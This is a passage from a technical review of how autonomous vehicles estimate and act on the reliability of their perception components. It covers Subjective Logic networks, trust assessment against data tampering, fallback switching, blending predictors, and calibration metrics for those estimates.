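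Bayesian updating can respond quickly if it allows the detector's success rate to change, whereas adding counts assumes that the rate is constant. Suppose engineers put the chance that conditions have changed at 1%. Under the tested conditions, 1% of frames violate the indicator, and after a change, 30% do. By Bayes' rule, one violation raises the probability of a change from 1% to 23%, and a second raises it to 90%. If ten clean frames follow the first violation instead, the probability returns to about 1%.

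This calculation reacts as quickly as the penalty and recovers from a single chance violation within ten frames. Its result is a probability, so engineers can compare it with how often conditions actually changed on recorded drives. However, they have to estimate the violation rate after a change they may never have observed and allow for consecutive frames that fail for the same reason. The penalty is easier to set up because it requires neither step, but it is also harder to check.

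## From single components to the whole system

The emergency brake depends on a chain of components, and averaging their estimates can greatly overstate how often the whole chain works. Suppose the detector succeeds in 50% of cases in fog, while the tracker, the decision module and the brakes succeed in 95%, 95% and 99% of cases when their input is right. The car stops only if all four work, which happens in 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 45% of cases, while the average of the four estimates is 85%.

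When components can replace one another, the average of their reliabilities is too low an estimate for the whole system. If a camera and a radar each detect 90% of pedestrians, fail independently, and can each trigger the brake alone, the car detects 99%.

Errors also pass from one component to the next. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the decision module receives input showing an empty street and decides not to brake. That decision is correct for the input, so a monitor that checks only the module's logic records a pass.

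### Passing an opinion downstream

A conditional opinion describes how well one component works when another is in a given state. For example, a car's planner, the module that chooses its path, chose a safe path in 36 of 38 test scenes in which the detector worked, but in only 2 of 38 other scenes in which the detector failed. With W = 2, the two conditional opinions are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). With a base rate of 0.5, their projected probabilities are 0.925 and 0.075.

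Deduction combines these with the current opinion about the detector. CUBICS uses the same operator for weather situations, but here the condition is the state of another component. After nine passes and one failure, the opinion about the detector is (0.75, 0.083, 0.167), and the planner's projected probability is:

P = 0.833 × 0.925 + 0.167 × 0.075 = 0.78

The planner's uncertainty mass is a weighted sum:

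u = b·u₁ + d·u₂ + u_D·û = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.083 × 0.05 + 0.167 × 0.90 = 0.19

Here b, d and u_D belong to the detector, and u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainty masses of the two conditional opinions. The last factor, û, is the planner's uncertainty mass if nobody knew anything about the detector. It is 0.90 because both conditional opinions contain at least 0.05 belief and 0.05 disbelief, so these amounts remain whatever the detector's state. The resulting opinion is (0.69, 0.12, 0.19).

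Missing evidence about the detector therefore remains missing evidence about the planner:

| Detector's record | Planner's P | Planner's u |
|---|---|---|
| 9 passes, 1 failure | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| No checks | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 500 passes, 500 failures | 0.50 | 0.05 |

### A driving system as a subjective network

Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2025), in *Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks*, extend this calculation to a whole driving system. A subjective network is a graph whose links carry opinions. One part of their graph follows the flow of data, so the planner depends on the components whose output it uses. The other part links each monitor to the component it checks. For each component, starting with the sensors, the method works as follows:

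1. It discounts each monitor's opinion by the trust in that monitor. Many monitors need data from other components, so deduction can lower this trust when one of those components is failing.
2. It combines the monitors' opinions about the component with cumulative fusion.
3. It multiplies the opinions about the component's inputs, which gives an opinion on every combination of working and failing inputs. Deduction turns this into an opinion about the component.
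4. It fuses the results of steps 2 and 3 cumulatively.

An artificial final node depends on every component whose output leaves the system. The opinion about this node is the overall assessment of the system. If a component has no monitor, engineers supply a fixed opinion, which can be vacuous.

The conditional opinions also encode redundancy. Suppose a tracker uses a camera and a radar that each have a projected probability of 0.83 and fail independently. Engineers need one conditional opinion for each combination:

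| Camera | Radar | P of the tracker if it needs both | P of the tracker if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Works | Fails | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Fails | Works | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Overall** | | **0.68** | **0.93** |

Orf and colleagues tested the framework on recordings from their research car, CoCar NextGen. The system consisted of a grid map of occupied space, a localization component, a lane map and a planner. Four monitors supplied opinions:

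- The localization monitor compares the estimated movement with odometry, using short-term and long-term windows like those in Griebel's method.
- One map monitor looks for implausible lanes, for example by how much their width varies.
- A second map monitor compares the lanes with the grid map.
- The planner's monitor measures how far each point of the planned path is from the centre of the lane and compares this with a learned distribution. Nearer points count more. With four points, an implausible first point removes 40% of the support for the path, and an implausible last point removes 10%.

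The opinions propagated through the network as intended. When Orf and colleagues set a low trust in the planner's monitor, the belief derived from it fell. When the opinion about the grid map worsened, trust in the map monitor that uses it also fell. All the monitors affected the overall opinion, the planner's most. However, the evaluation does not record when the car's software actually failed, so it cannot show whether the overall opinion was right. It also includes no pair of redundant inputs.

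### When a good monitor hides a bad input

The method's last step, cumulative fusion, can hide an upstream failure because it is itself a kind of weighted average. Suppose the detector in the earlier example is certainly failing. Deduction then gives the planner the opinion (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), which is equivalent to 2 passes and 36 failures. If the planner's own monitor has recorded 950 passes and 50 failures, fusion gives 952 passes and 86 failures. The projected probability is then 0.92, even though the planner has a safe path in fewer than one in ten such cases.

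Fusion is reasonable if the monitor checks the planner's output against an independent reference, because the monitor's record then already includes the effects of bad input. The lane-centre monitor has no such reference. If the car is a metre from its estimated position, the planner can still draw a path along the middle of the mapped lane, and the monitor will count that path as normal. For such a monitor, engineers could instead use the record as the conditional opinion for good input and then apply deduction. The projected probability with a failing detector would stay at 0.075.

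### Who sets the conditional opinions

Engineers choose the conditional opinions in the framework. Orf and colleagues specified that the map monitor, which uses the grid map and the position, works only if both inputs do. This is a plausible assumption about the software rather than a measurement.

Each additional input doubles the number of conditional opinions that engineers must assume. A component with two inputs needs 4, one with five needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. Engineers can reduce the number with simple rules such as "any two of these three sensors are enough", but these rules ignore partial failures.

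The hardest value to set is the one for a failing input, because ordinary test drives contain few failures. This value matters more as the detector becomes less reliable. If engineers assume that the planner copes with a failed detector in 50% of cases instead of 7.5%, the planner's projected probability rises only from 0.78 to 0.85 while the detector is healthy, but from 0.33 to 0.63 when the detector's own projected probability drops to 0.3. Engineers can collect the missing data by deleting or shifting the detector's boxes in a simulator and counting how often the planner still chooses a safe path.

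### Dependencies that the graph leaves out

Multiplying the opinions about two inputs assumes that the inputs are independent. If a camera and a radar each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. If half of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, they fail together 5.3% of the time. A car that assumed independence would then underestimate the risk of losing both sensors by a factor of more than five.

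When all components must work, the same omission makes the estimate too low. Both sensors work 81% of the time if their failures are independent, but 85% of the time with the shared cause. Overlooking a common cause is therefore most dangerous in systems that engineers made redundant for safety.

In the test system of Orf and colleagues, the planner uses the lane map and the position, and both monitors of the lane map also need the position. Doubt about the position therefore enters the planner's estimate directly and again through the map. Orf and colleagues give a formula only for independent inputs, so it does not cover this case.

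The framework also requires a graph without loops, because each opinion must be complete before the next calculation uses it. For this reason, Orf and colleagues leave out a monitor's dependence on the component it checks, even though most monitors use that component's data. A driving system with real feedback, such as a tracker that directs the detector to certain parts of the image, would need a different treatment.

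### Opinions as a common output format

In *A Unified Self-Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Stacks Using Subjective Logic*, Wodtko, Griebel and colleagues (2025) propose an interface between monitors and the rest of the software in which every self-assessment module outputs an opinion that later modules can combine and use. Developers can add the framework to an existing car without changing the software that drives it. This takes less engineering work than building a complete graph with conditional opinions.

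The monitors in Orf's test car share a format, but their numbers have different meanings. The planner monitor's uncertainty mass grows with the number of lane sequences the path might follow. The map monitors base their opinions on how often their methods judged lanes correctly in the past. The localization monitor converts a degree of conflict into an opinion. An uncertainty mass of 0.1 could therefore stand for an ambiguous junction or for 18 past checks, and cumulative fusion would treat both as 18 checks. Besides the format, a usable interface has to specify the statement each opinion is about, the prior weight W and the period the evidence covers.

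### Data that an attacker may have changed

A detector's output passes through several computers on its way to the brake, and an attacker could alter it at any of them. The Trust Assessment Framework addresses this risk, and *WIP* (Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for data inside one vehicle. Its example is a cruise control that coordinates its speed with surrounding vehicles and needs the car's own position. A satellite receiver produces the position and sends it to a zonal controller, which connects the devices in one part of the car and forwards the position to the central computer.

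The trust model is a chain of three opinions: the computer's about the controller, the controller's about the receiver, and the receiver's about the position. Trust discounting along the chain gives the computer's opinion about the position. The statement being judged is that nobody has tampered with the data.

Evidence about the controller comes from its security controls. Before release, security engineers list the possible attacks and give each a risk level from 0 to 4. In the example, the seven risk levels add up to 18. The engineers then repeat the analysis for each control, with only that control added. A control's weight is the amount by which it reduces the total risk, divided by the sum of all the controls' reductions.

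| Security control | Total risk with this control | Weight | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec, which protects messages on a network link | 10 | 0.30 | Working | Working |
| Secure boot, which checks software at start-up | 14 | 0.15 | Working | Not working |
| Control-flow integrity, which detects altered program execution | 15 | 0.11 | Not working | Not working |
| TLS, which encrypts data from end to end | 9 | 0.33 | Working | No evidence |
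| Hardware security module, which guards cryptographic keys | 15 | 0.11 | No evidence | Not working |

The risk analysis also sets a starting opinion, here (0.25, 0.18, 0.57). The belief, 0.25, reflects the risk that remains if every control in the table fails, and the disbelief, 0.18, reflects the risk that remains if they all work. While the car runs, evidence that a control is working moves its share of the 0.57 to belief, and evidence that it is not working moves that share to disbelief. Without evidence, the share stays where it is.

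In the first scenario, the opinion about the controller becomes (0.70, 0.24, 0.06). With fixed opinions for the other two links, the position has a projected probability of 0.68, above the required 0.6, so the computer accepts it. In the second, the opinion about the controller is (0.42, 0.39, 0.19), and the position's projected probability is only 0.46, so the computer rejects it.

Hermann and colleagues made up the risk levels for illustration and did not derive the threshold, so the scenarios demonstrate the calculation but do not test its accuracy. The verdict also depends on the base rate, which they set to 0.1 because the computer has little experience with the controller. With a base rate of 0.5, the position in the second scenario would have a projected probability of 0.74, and the computer would trust it. This is because trust discounting turns disbelief in the controller into uncertainty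 mass about the position, and a higher base rate turns much of that mass back into probability.

As further limits, they note that two controls may protect better together than their separate weights suggest, and that a control that detects an actual attack may justify complete disbelief. Security controls also provide evidence only about tampering, not about whether a detector misses pedestrians in fog.

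### Trust found and trust required

Later versions extend the framework to data from outside the car. *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust* (Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data from other vehicles, where an attacker might inject false messages. Misbehaviour detectors, which look for implausible messages, provide some of the evidence, but they cannot detect every threat. Their output must also be converted into an opinion, which *Hyperparameter Optimization-Based Trust Quantification for Misbehavior Detection Systems* (Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues, 2025) does with an automated search for suitable settings.

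This work is part of the EU project CONNECT. According to CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, the project's engineers define the trust models and the types of evidence in a design phase. At run time, the system adds attestation, a device's cryptographic proof that its configuration is intact.

5GAA's *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from an industry association, builds on the project. It separates the actual trustworthiness level, calculated from current evidence, from the required trustworthiness level, which depends on the task and the situation. In its main example, a car must decide whether to brake in response to a message from another vehicle. A digital signature proves who sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but the sender's sensors may still have been wrong.

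The required level has separate thresholds for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which engineers derive from analyses of security threats and safety hazards. This is stricter than a single threshold. The position in Hermann's first scenario passes at 0.68, but its opinion is (0.64, 0, 0.36), so it would fail if the task allowed an uncertainty mass of at most 0.3. 5GAA presents Subjective Logic as one suitable method but does not prescribe it, and lists the comparison of the two levels as an open technical question.

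### Robots that share uncertain observations

Machines that pool their observations can correct one another's errors. Petrovska, Neuss and colleagues (2021), in *Run-time Reasoning from Uncertain Observations with Subjective Logic*, simulated robots that look for dirt in a 10 by 10 metre room. Each robot forms an opinion on whether there is dirt in each cell of the room within its 3.5-metre sensor range. The opinion's uncertainty mass grows with distance, from 0 at the robot to 0.99 at the edge of its range. A central controller fuses the opinions and sends a robot to a cell once the projected probability of dirt there reaches a threshold.

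In one experiment, the first robot had a 50% probability of false detections. Working alone, it drove to real dirt in about half of its completed tasks. With a second robot whose false-detection probability was 10%, the share rose to about 70%, and with five robots it was higher still.

Cumulative fusion worked for the first few minutes, but then the robots stopped cleaning. The controller had collected so much evidence of empty cells that new dirt could not change its opinions. An observation of (0, 0.7, 0.3) counts as 4.7 checks. If a robot watches an empty cell for five minutes at one observation per second, the controller stores 1,400 checks against dirt. If dirt then appears, raising the projected probability of dirt to 0.8 takes four times as much opposing evidence, or about 20 minutes of observation.

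Consensus and compromise fusion did even worse, because agreement between robots rarely built up enough belief to reach the threshold. Petrovska and colleagues therefore combined the two operators. The controller normally uses cumulative fusion, but switches to consensus and compromise fusion when a new observation contradicts a stored opinion whose uncertainty mass is below 0.1. The conflict raises that mass, so later observations can change the opinion again. With this rule, the robots cleaned at a steady rate throughout the 45-minute runs. Decaying counts would also have prevented the problem, but the experiments did not include them.

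A stricter threshold improved accuracy only a little. With two robots that both had a 50% probability of false detections, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the share of real dirt among completed tasks from 46% to 58%, but reduced the average number of completed tasks from 80 to 26. Each average comes from five runs, and the results varied widely.

### Building up trust before an attack

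The entrenched opinions in the robot experiment came from honest sensors, but an attacker can create them on purpose. Suppose a car counts the correct and false reports from another vehicle and stops relying on it when the projected probability falls below 0.8:

| Sender's record before the attack | False reports until P falls below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 10 correct reports | 2 |
| 1,000 correct reports | 250 |
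| Long record of correct reports, counts decay by 0.99 | 22 |

At ten reports a second, the sender with 1,000 correct reports could lie for 25 seconds. Decaying counts reduce this to about two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h still travels about 30 metres. The figures in the table also depend on the car detecting each false report immediately. If the sender falsely claims that a hidden junction is clear, the car may not detect the error until it reaches the junction.

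A patient attacker can avoid crossing the threshold. If one in ten of a vehicle's reports is false, its projected probability stays at about 0.9 indefinitely. The attacker loses nothing by sending correct reports about parked cars, and can save the false ones for moments when they matter. Keeping separate opinions for separate kinds of report makes this harder, as does giving more weight to reports that could trigger braking.

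Attackers can also invent vehicles. Suppose a car's own scanner has made 10 checks indicating that a junction is occupied, and 20 invented vehicles each report that it is free, with an opinion equivalent to two checks. Cumulative fusion adds these up to 40 checks against 10, which gives a projected probability of 0.79 that the junction is free. If the car cannot verify that the senders are separate vehicles, it should first average the senders' opinions and count them as one source.

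The in-vehicle version of the Trust Assessment Framework is less exposed to a slow build-up of trust, because it calculates belief and disbelief from the risk analysis and the current state of the security controls. A long record of good behavior can still raise trust in a controller, because the base rate can come from past observations, and a higher base rate raises the projected probability. An attacker outside the car can also feed false signals to the satellite receiver while all the security controls are working.

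An attacker may also want the car to distrust good data. In Hermann's first scenario, the attacker could do this by blocking the status reports for MACsec and TLS. The belief in the controller would drop from 0.70 to 0.34 and the projected probability of the position from 0.68 to 0.41, so the car would reject a correct position even though no security control had failed.

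## What the system does with the estimate

An estimate of the pedestrian detector's reliability makes the car safer only if it changes how the car drives. The car can switch to a fallback, blend the detector's output with the fallback's, adjust the settings of other components, slow down, or hand control to a person. Each response needs a rule for when it starts.

### How the uncertainty mass affects a decision

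The simplest rule is to trust the detector if its projected probability P is at least 0.8. Records of 9 passes in 10 checks and 900 in 1,000 both meet this threshold. A more cautious rule applies the same threshold to the lower 5% point of the matching Beta distribution, which the true success rate exceeds with 95% probability. That point is about 0.64 for the short record and 0.88 for the long one, so only the long record qualifies.

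The car can also apply the threshold to belief, which counts all missing evidence against the detector:

| Quantity that must reach 0.8 | 9 passes, 1 failure | 900 passes, 100 failures | Checks needed at a steady 90% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected probability | 0.83 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Belief | 0.75 | 0.90 | 16 |
| Lower 5% point | 0.64 | 0.88 | 40 to 50 |

The cautious rules delay the use of a good detector, as the last column shows.

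For a single decision with fixed penalties, the uncertainty mass u makes no difference, because the expected penalty depends only on P. Suppose engineers assign a penalty of 100 points to a detector failure and 40 to slowing down for a pedestrian. An unchecked detector and one with 500 passes and 500 failures both have P = 0.5. Relying on either has an expected penalty of 50 points, so the car should slow down in both cases.

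The uncertainty mass matters if the car can collect more evidence before deciding. Relying on the detector becomes the better choice once P exceeds 0.6. With a flat starting distribution, ten more checks have a 36% chance of raising P above 0.6 for the unchecked detector. The same checks would hardly change P for the tested detector, so there is no reason to wait for them. The uncertainty mass also matters if the car will use the same estimate many times. If the true success rate is 0.64 instead of 0.83, every decision based on the estimate has the same error.

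5GAA's framework sets separate limits for belief, disbelief and uncertainty mass. The required belief rises with the risk, and the permitted disbelief depends on how much remaining risk the manufacturer has accepted. Because the three numbers add up to 1, one limit can make another redundant. If belief must be at least 0.8, for example, uncertainty mass cannot exceed 0.2, so a maximum of 0.3 has no effect. 5GAA considers the method well validated for security but says its use for safety needs further study.

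### Switching while the fallback still works

A fallback helps only if it is safe in the situation where it takes over. Suppose the fallback is a radar that triggers the brakes and reliably detects pedestrians only within 15 metres. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 15 metres from 43 km/h. Above 43 km/h, the radar cannot replace the detector, however badly the detector is performing, so the car has to slow down before it switches.

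According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the fallback has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again. It does not have to match the learned component's abilities, so a radar that cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist may be good enough.

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the machine. A decision module predicts where that controller's next command will lead and allows the command only if a verified fallback controller could still recover from there. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

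In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied this to a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Before operation, they calculated the combinations of sideways and heading error from which the fallback could return to the path without leaving this corridor. These safe regions depend on how sharply the path curves, so they calculated one for each range of curvature. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and combines the regions that apply. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average, but the advance calculation took over an hour and a half for each fallback controller.

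They then made the high-performance controller steer in the wrong direction. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same motion equations as the proof, looking ahead one control step of 0.05 seconds kept the robot within 0.98 metres of the path. With the same look-ahead, the real robot strayed up to 11.4 metres from it.

| Look-ahead on the real robot | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m |
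| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.7 m |

The proof used simplified equations that left out effects such as wheel slip. The longer look-ahead made up for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues chose it by experiment, so the proof does not cover the real robot. They also tested a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. In three runs with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, and the fallback intervened about once per run.

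Simplex does not need an estimate of the network's reliability because it checks the consequences of each command. But that check depends on accurate information about the machine's situation, so Simplex can wrongly approve a dangerous command if the detector has missed a pedestrian. A car therefore needs both a trust estimate for its perception and a check like the one in Simplex for whether the fallback can still take over.

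The trust estimate also has to react early enough. With a sliding window of 100 checks, P took 24 checks in fog to fall below 0.8. At ten checks a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time, which is more than its stopping distance.

### Preventing rapid switching

An estimate close to its threshold can make the car switch to and from the detector many times a minute. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning to the detector than for leaving it. Suppose the car counts the last 20 checks, leaves the detector when P falls below 0.8 and returns when P reaches 0.9. It then leaves at 16 passes or fewer, returns at 19 or more, and stays in its current mode at 17 or 18.

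Another method is a minimum dwell time, a period during which the car must remain in the fallback. This also helps keep the car stable. A machine can become unstable if it alternates too quickly between two controllers, even if each is stable on its own, and a pause lets the disturbance from one switch die down before the next. The delay should apply only to leaving the fallback, since a car that has to wait before entering it continues to rely on a failing detector.

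Jäger and colleagues' robot returns to the high-performance controller once it is inside a small region around the path where they have proved that the fallback is stable, so they don't use a fixed dwell time. They can shrink this region to add hysteresis, but shrinking it by 10% or 20% had no systematic effect in their simulations, probably because the region was already well inside the limits for switching.

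### Blending a neural predictor with a simple model

Instead of switching between the learned component and the fallback, a system can blend their commands. This makes the transition smoother, but Jäger and colleagues point out that blended commands are hard to prove safe, because the two controllers can cancel each other out. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

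TrustMHE, the method of Ullrich and colleagues, avoids this problem by blending costs instead of commands. It uses a neural network that predicts six possible paths for each nearby road user, with a confidence for each path. The planner generates 200 candidate manoeuvres and assigns each a cost, which rises if the car would come close to a predicted position. The fallback is a physical model that assumes road users keep their current speed and rate of turning. TrustMHE combines the two as follows:

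traffic cost = ω × cost from the network + (1 − ω) × cost from the simple model

If the network predicts that a cyclist will turn and the simple model predicts that the cyclist will go straight, the planner can avoid both predicted positions.

The weight ω depends on how accurate the network has recently been. TrustMHE takes predictions from a few steps ago and measures how far they were from the road users' actual positions. It then updates the weight:

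ω = 0.25 × previous ω + 0.75 × 2/(1 + e^d)

Here d is the average error, weighted by the confidence in each path and divided by the number of paths. If the six confidences add to 1 and distances are in metres, a steady average error of 1 metre gives a weight of 0.92, and 6 metres gives 0.54. The network therefore keeps most of the influence unless it is badly wrong.

Ullrich and colleagues tested TrustMHE in simulated overtaking, junction and city traffic, with cautious, balanced and aggressive planner settings. The simulation continued after a crash, so one run could include several crashes.

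| | Without TrustMHE (144 runs) | With TrustMHE (720 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Runs without a crash | 36% | 51% |
| Mean progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% |

The reductions in crashes are statistically significant and the car's progress did not change significantly, so the car did not become safer simply by driving less far. But it still crashed in about half of the runs, and in the crash-free runs its closest distance to another road user averaged only about 1 centimetre, with or without TrustMHE.

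The experiment cannot show that the trust estimate caused the improvement, because Ullrich and colleagues compared TrustMHE only with the network alone. They did not test the simple model alone or a blend with a fixed weight, such as 0.8. Adding a second prediction could reduce crashes even without a trust estimate, because the planner then avoids more of the places where a road user might be.

The 720 runs add to this doubt. They used five settings for how far back TrustMHE looks, from 1 to 30 steps, and the number of crashes did not differ significantly between them. Prediction errors usually grow with time, so the weight should be higher with 1 step than with 30. If the exact weight mattered, the number of crashes would probably have differed too, although a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

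The weight also does not depend on the fallback's error. If a cyclist swerves and the network is wrong by 6 metres while the simple fallback model is wrong by 10, TrustMHE still moves almost half of the weight to the worse prediction. Comparing the two errors would prevent this.

Ullrich and colleagues draw on Subjective Logic's idea of judging reliability from experience, but TrustMHE outputs only the weight ω, without an uncertainty mass, so a weight of 0.9 could come from observing one cyclist or fifty vehicles. If it output a Subjective Logic opinion instead, the planner could use the belief as the weight, and the network would gain influence only as evidence accumulated.

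### Adapting the parameters of a tracking filter

A car usually cannot retrain its detector on the road, but it can change how much other components rely on it. When a Kalman filter corrects its prediction of a pedestrian's position, for example, it gives the detector's measurement this weight:

(prediction's standard deviation)² / [(prediction's standard deviation)² + (measurement's standard deviation)²]

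Suppose the filter predicts a pedestrian at 10 metres and the detector reports 10.8 metres. If both have an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the combined estimate is 10.4 metres. If a self-assessment shows that the detector's errors are three times as large as assumed, the measurement's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the estimate becomes 10.08 metres.

Griebel and colleagues named such an adaptive filter as their next goal when they introduced the self-assessing filter in 2020. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Based on Subjective Logic Self-Assessment* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents several ways to adjust the noise assumptions during operation, mainly for filters with more than one sensor, and compares them with existing adaptive filters.

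The adjustment can do harm if the filter misidentifies why the measurements differ from its predictions. When a pedestrian suddenly starts to run, the two differ even though the measurements are right. A filter that responded by giving the detector less weight would lose track of the pedestrian just as the danger increased. Comparing several sensors can help the filter distinguish detector errors from real changes in motion. The filter can also change its settings only when the uncertainty mass of the self-assessment is low, so that a few unusual measurements do not trigger a change.

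### Slowing down when the network is unsure

Reducing speed gives a car more time to collect evidence and shortens its stopping distance. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this on a driverless racing car that follows a track marked by cones. A neural network classifies the track ahead as straight or as an easy, medium or hard turn to the left or right. It classified 75.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard network.

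The car scales its speed according to the entropy of each classification. Entropy measures predictive uncertainty. It is 0 if the network is certain of one class and 2.81 bits if all seven classes are equally likely.

| Entropy | Share of the requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% |

On a normal track, the car stayed near full speed on straights and gentle curves and slowed in some tighter sections, at times almost to a stop. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, it drove slowly for much of the run. The rule therefore works as intended on a real car. But Manchingal and colleagues show only speed traces and do not compare lap times or how often the car left the track, so the safety benefit is unknown.

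The thresholds are surprisingly permissive. If the network splits its probability equally among four of the seven layouts, the entropy is 2 bits and the car continues at full speed. Entropy also doesn't account for what the classes mean. Confusing an easy right turn with a medium one is much less dangerous than confusing a hard left with a hard right, but both can have the same entropy.

Because the rule applies to each image separately, an entropy that fluctuates around 2.6 makes the car alternate between 60% throttle and none. Hysteresis would help here too. The car keeps its speed when the network's output is wrong but has low entropy, so the rule also needs evidence from outside the network.

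### Handing over to a person

The car can also ask the driver to take over, but this is too slow for a sudden failure. If the driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. The car has to remain safe for that long, and longer if the driver does not respond, so it still needs an automatic fallback.

The driver's trust matters as well. Drivers may not watch the road if they trust the system too much, or may switch off a working system if they trust it too little. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a prototype that compares a person's trust with the machine's estimated trustworthiness. They tested it with a chatbot, not a vehicle. Fifteen people used the chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks, in 144 recorded steps altogether.

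CRiDiT represents the person's trust as a Subjective Logic opinion, based on whether the person accepts each answer and on ratings of qualities such as reliability. It calculates the machine's trustworthiness with Dempster–Shafer theory and a rule that redistributes conflicting belief. It then reduces each to a single number and subtracts the machine's trustworthiness from the person's trust. A difference above a threshold counts as over-trust, and one below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. In either case, CRiDiT displays a warning, such as a reminder to check the output.

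Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold, 0.06, for legal tasks so that CRiDiT would intervene most readily there. But it intervened in only 64% of the legal steps, compared with 82% of the financial ones, where the threshold was 0.07, because the differences were generally larger in the financial tasks. Setting a lower threshold for riskier tasks therefore does not guarantee more interventions in them.

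Every session also began with a finding of under-trust, before anyone had used the chatbot for the task. The finding reflected the choice of 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test, as the machine's starting value. Participants' starting values averaged 0.66. A car could produce the same kind of finding if it compared a new driver's trust with a detector's recall on clear-day images.

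When CRiDiT found over-trust and displayed only the standard warning, the person's trust stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps. Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the person's trust and the machine's score in all six cases of over-trust, but mainly because the correction raised the score. The researchers assigned the evidence behind that score by hand and chose when to intervene, so the study cannot show which response leads people to make better decisions.

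Ding and colleagues conclude that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of two single numbers. They propose adjusting the trigger to the uncertainty of the estimates and waiting for enough evidence about the task at hand before judging that there is over-trust or under-trust.

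## Testing whether the estimates are right

A car's estimate that its pedestrian detector passes 90% of its checks can be wrong because the true rate differs from 90%, or because the uncertainty mass u implies more evidence than the car has. To test for either error, engineers need to know how often the detector really worked, from a source other than the monitors behind the estimate. The monitors' results would match the estimate even if the monitors missed a third of all failures.

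### What to compare an estimate with

Labelled recordings are the most direct reference. Engineers count how many of the labelled pedestrians the detector missed while the estimate was high. The recordings capture real conditions, but labelling is expensive, and a good detector rarely fails in a set small enough to label. The right choice of recordings also depends on the purpose of the test. Dong and colleagues separate debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures occur in use. A collection of difficult scenes is good for debugging, but it can't be used to estimate the failure rate on the road.

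Engineers can also inject faults, for example by freezing a position, shifting a map or deleting the detector's bounding boxes. Because they choose when the fault begins, they can measure how long the car takes to react. These tests don't show how often such faults occur, and they cover only faults that someone thought of.

The easiest way to check whether the calculation is sound is to test it in a simulation, where the programmer sets the true failure rate and can repeat the same drive thousands of times. This does not show whether real failures follow the programmed pattern.

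The last option is to wait for the outcome. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe this for a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor allows the manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, recordings of the next few seconds show whether that was right. If it intervenes, the manoeuvre is not completed, so a safe stop does not prove that the car needed to brake. Assessors then have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened, including how other road users would have moved, and the result depends on the model they use. For the emergency brake, false alarms are therefore harder to confirm than misses.

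### Measures that test the projected probability

Let Pᵢ be the projected probability just before check i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the detector passes the check and 0 if it fails. With N checks in total, three common measures are:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ(Pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Calibration error = Σ (n_g/N) · |average P in group g − share of passes in group g|

Separation = (pairs in which the pass had the higher P + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs of one pass and one failure

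For the calibration error, checks are grouped by their value of P, and n_g is the number of checks in group g. Separation, the measure used earlier, is the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose that half of all checks take place in clear air, where the detector passes 90%, and half in fog, where it passes 50%. Three cars report different estimates:

| P in clear air | P in fog | Brier score | Calibration error | Separation |
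|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.74 |

The first car's estimate stays at 0.7 with or without fog, and it is perfectly calibrated because 70% of all checks are passes. The third car's estimates rank the two conditions correctly but greatly overstate the detector's reliability in both. If that car slowed down only when P fell below 0.8, it would drive through the fog at full speed. Calibration error reveals only the third car's fault and separation only the first's, so a study needs to report both. The Brier score is worse when either fault is present but does not show which one it is.

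Even a perfect estimate of the detector's reliability cannot reach a separation of 1 here, because passes and failures occur in random order within the fog, and an estimate of the average rate cannot distinguish them.

### Missed failures, false alarms and delay

A car that has to switch to a fallback needs an alarm, and for alarms engineers count events:

Missed-failure rate = faults without an alarm / all faults

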